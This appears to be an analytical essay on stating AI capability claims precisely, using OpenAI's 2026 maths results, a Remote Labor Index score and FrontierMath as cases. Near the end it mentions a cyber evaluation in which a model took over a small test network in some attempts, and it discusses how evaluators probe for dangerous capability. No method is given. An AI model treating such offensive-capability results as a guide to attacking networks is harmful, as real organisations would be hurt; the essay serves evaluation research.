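OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The release had 722 papers in 372 "families". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, adds that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Written in the form, the claim is roughly this:

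> As of October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solves or makes progress on about 9% of some 4,000 open mathematics problems. Nearly every paper comes from one prompt to one agent, and the average result takes about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

The 9% depends on what counts as success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

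| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row leaves out many correct results, because OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs.

The choice of problems makes a bigger difference. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese business news report from September, describes a chart on which the same model's highest score was almost 48% of a selected set of open problems passed. That is five times the October rate, though some of the difference may come from the amount of computing used to reach the highest score. The chart also provides the missing baseline, at least for another model. The best score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous model, was about a third as high, or roughly 32 percentage points lower.

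The three-hour figure is an average over results, not a limit on attempts, and it excludes problems on which the model made no progress. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000. If a failed problem cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 problems per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Each full solution would have cost between $1,700 and $17,000. These figures could be higher if the model worked longest on the problems it couldn't solve.

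In September, the same model used a far larger budget to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof, which shows that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

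"This model can solve a Millennium Prize Problem" and "this model needs about three hours per result" are both true, but nobody has shown that it can solve one in three hours. The same issue arises on a smaller scale in the October release, where two results, including a famous one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure. The three-hour average may therefore be a poor guide to how long they took.

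It is also unclear which version of the model the claim covers. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training the model on 28 August. The Navier–Stokes proof was finished eight days later, and the papers came out a month after that. OpenAI refers to one model throughout, but it may have trained the model further in between.

Outsiders can't run the model, but they can check its proofs, which is enough to establish that it found them. They can't check the 9%, because only OpenAI saw the failures. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* from August, left out the failures. It put the cost of the tokens needed to solve "these problems" at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read this as under $2,000 for each problem, although it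 could also mean $2,000 for all ten. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

The October release was better because it gave the number of problems tried. Constantin reports that an independent group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published the average cost across all the results and the prompts for ten of them. If it had published the cost of every attempt, including the failures, readers could have plotted success against computing cost.

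### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% at "high effort" and refers readers to a longer document for the methods.

> As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on and its effort set to "high", produces work at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

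"High effort" names a setting and doesn't specify how much computing the model used. The same table gives an "Xhigh" score on another benchmark, so "high" isn't the top setting, and Fable 5.2's best attainable score could be above 41.3%. The other models in the comparison ran at their highest settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 17.9%. A higher setting therefore doesn't explain Fable 5.2's lead, but greater token use could. Two models at the same setting might use very different numbers of tokens, and Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

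Fable 5.2 is also cheaper, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. It completes 2.3 times as many projects to a professional standard. If both models use the same number of tokens per project, it completes 2.9 times as many per dollar. If Fable 5.2 uses three times as many tokens per project, it completes slightly fewer per dollar than Fable 5.1.

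The number of attempts could change the headline figure more than either. If a client could ask for three versions of each project and recognise a good one, the success rate would be 41% if the model always succeeds or always fails on a given project, and 80% if every attempt is independent. Real models fall in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard problems (13%) in each of two runs, and 8 (17%) across both. The expected combined rate would have been 23% if the runs had been independent.

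The baseline is the hardest number to interpret. Fable 5.2's 41.3% should be compared with the score a second, equally skilled professional would get on the same projects, which could be far below 100%. On every project, at least one of the two professionals would do at least as well as the other. Since they are equally skilled, each would do so equally often, so the second professional would score at least 50%, and higher if they sometimes tied. Without a score for a second professional, nobody can say how far Fable 5.2 is from human level on these projects.

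Finally, this claim covers more than one model, because a less capable Claude model answers when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology. This should rarely matter for ordinary freelance work. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and its sister model Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic lists only Mythos 5.2's scores for cybersecurity, so a reader can't tell from the page what an ordinary customer could do with Fable 5.2.

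### Objections to the form

Most of the eleven parts of a claim are settings that the testers chose and know exactly, but p is uncertain. An interval covers the uncertainty from a small number of runs, but not mistakes in the tasks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found errors that affected two of its hardest FrontierMath problems and corrected earlier scores. With 48 problems, one wrong grade moves a score by two percentage points. Rough figures should be rounded, because a claim with so many parts can look more exact than the evidence behind it. A preparation cost to the nearest power of ten is usually enough, just as cryptographers care whether an attack takes 2⁶⁰ or 2¹²⁰ steps but seldom whether it takes 2¹²⁰ or 2¹²¹.

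This objection doesn't undermine capability claims, but it partly undermines inability claims, because their p is a judgement about methods the evaluator never tried. The evaluator should describe p as a judgement and list the methods that failed.

People may also find the full form unreadable, but better presentation can fix that. Cryptographers say "128-bit security" and keep the definition for those who need it. An evaluator could likewise publish a short headline and put the rest in a table. The headline should keep any limit that would change the reader's conclusion if it moved by a factor of ten. For The Last Ones, that includes the token limit, since no model has completed the attack with 10 million tokens. "In 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens each, Mythos Preview took over a small undefended network that testers had let it into" is longer than "Mythos Preview can take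 over a company network", but it is still easy to read.

The mismatch between test tasks and real targets weakens these claims more. Suppose a model succeeds on D with probability p, and a share r of real targets are no harder for the method than those in D. The model then succeeds on at least rp of real targets. If p is 30% and one company network in ten is as easy as The Last Ones, this lower bound is 3%. For an inability claim, suppose instead that a share r of real targets are at least as hard as those in D. The success rate on real targets could then be as high as rp + (1 − r), which is about 11% even if p is only 1% and r is 90%. Both bounds depend on r, which is still a guess even when the claim states p precisely.

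A developer's familiarity with the tasks can widen the mismatch. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 that Epoch AI used, so Epoch AI withholds the other 20. A claim should report results separately for tasks the developer could and couldn't have seen. The objection limits the form to claims about D, and applying them to the world requires a separate argument about r.

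Human skill is the hardest part to count. Under a dollar limit on preparation, a brilliant prompt and a useless one count the same if both took an hour to write. The limit also leaves out free information. OpenAI says it started work on the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. A team that believes a solution is within reach will commit 10,000 agents to a problem it might otherwise have left alone, and no budget would show the value of such a rumour.

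Skill matters less for a capability claim whose method is public, because the skill is already in the prompt or scaffold, which a beginner can copy. Anyone can now use the ten prompts that OpenAI published, however much skill went into writing them. For an inability claim, evaluators have to describe people instead of money, as RAND does with the reference teams in its classes of attacker. They might write that eight specialists in network attacks, given three months and access to the model's weights, found no method that works more than 1% of the time. Such a claim can reasonably cover teams of similar skill, but a more inventive team might still find a method.
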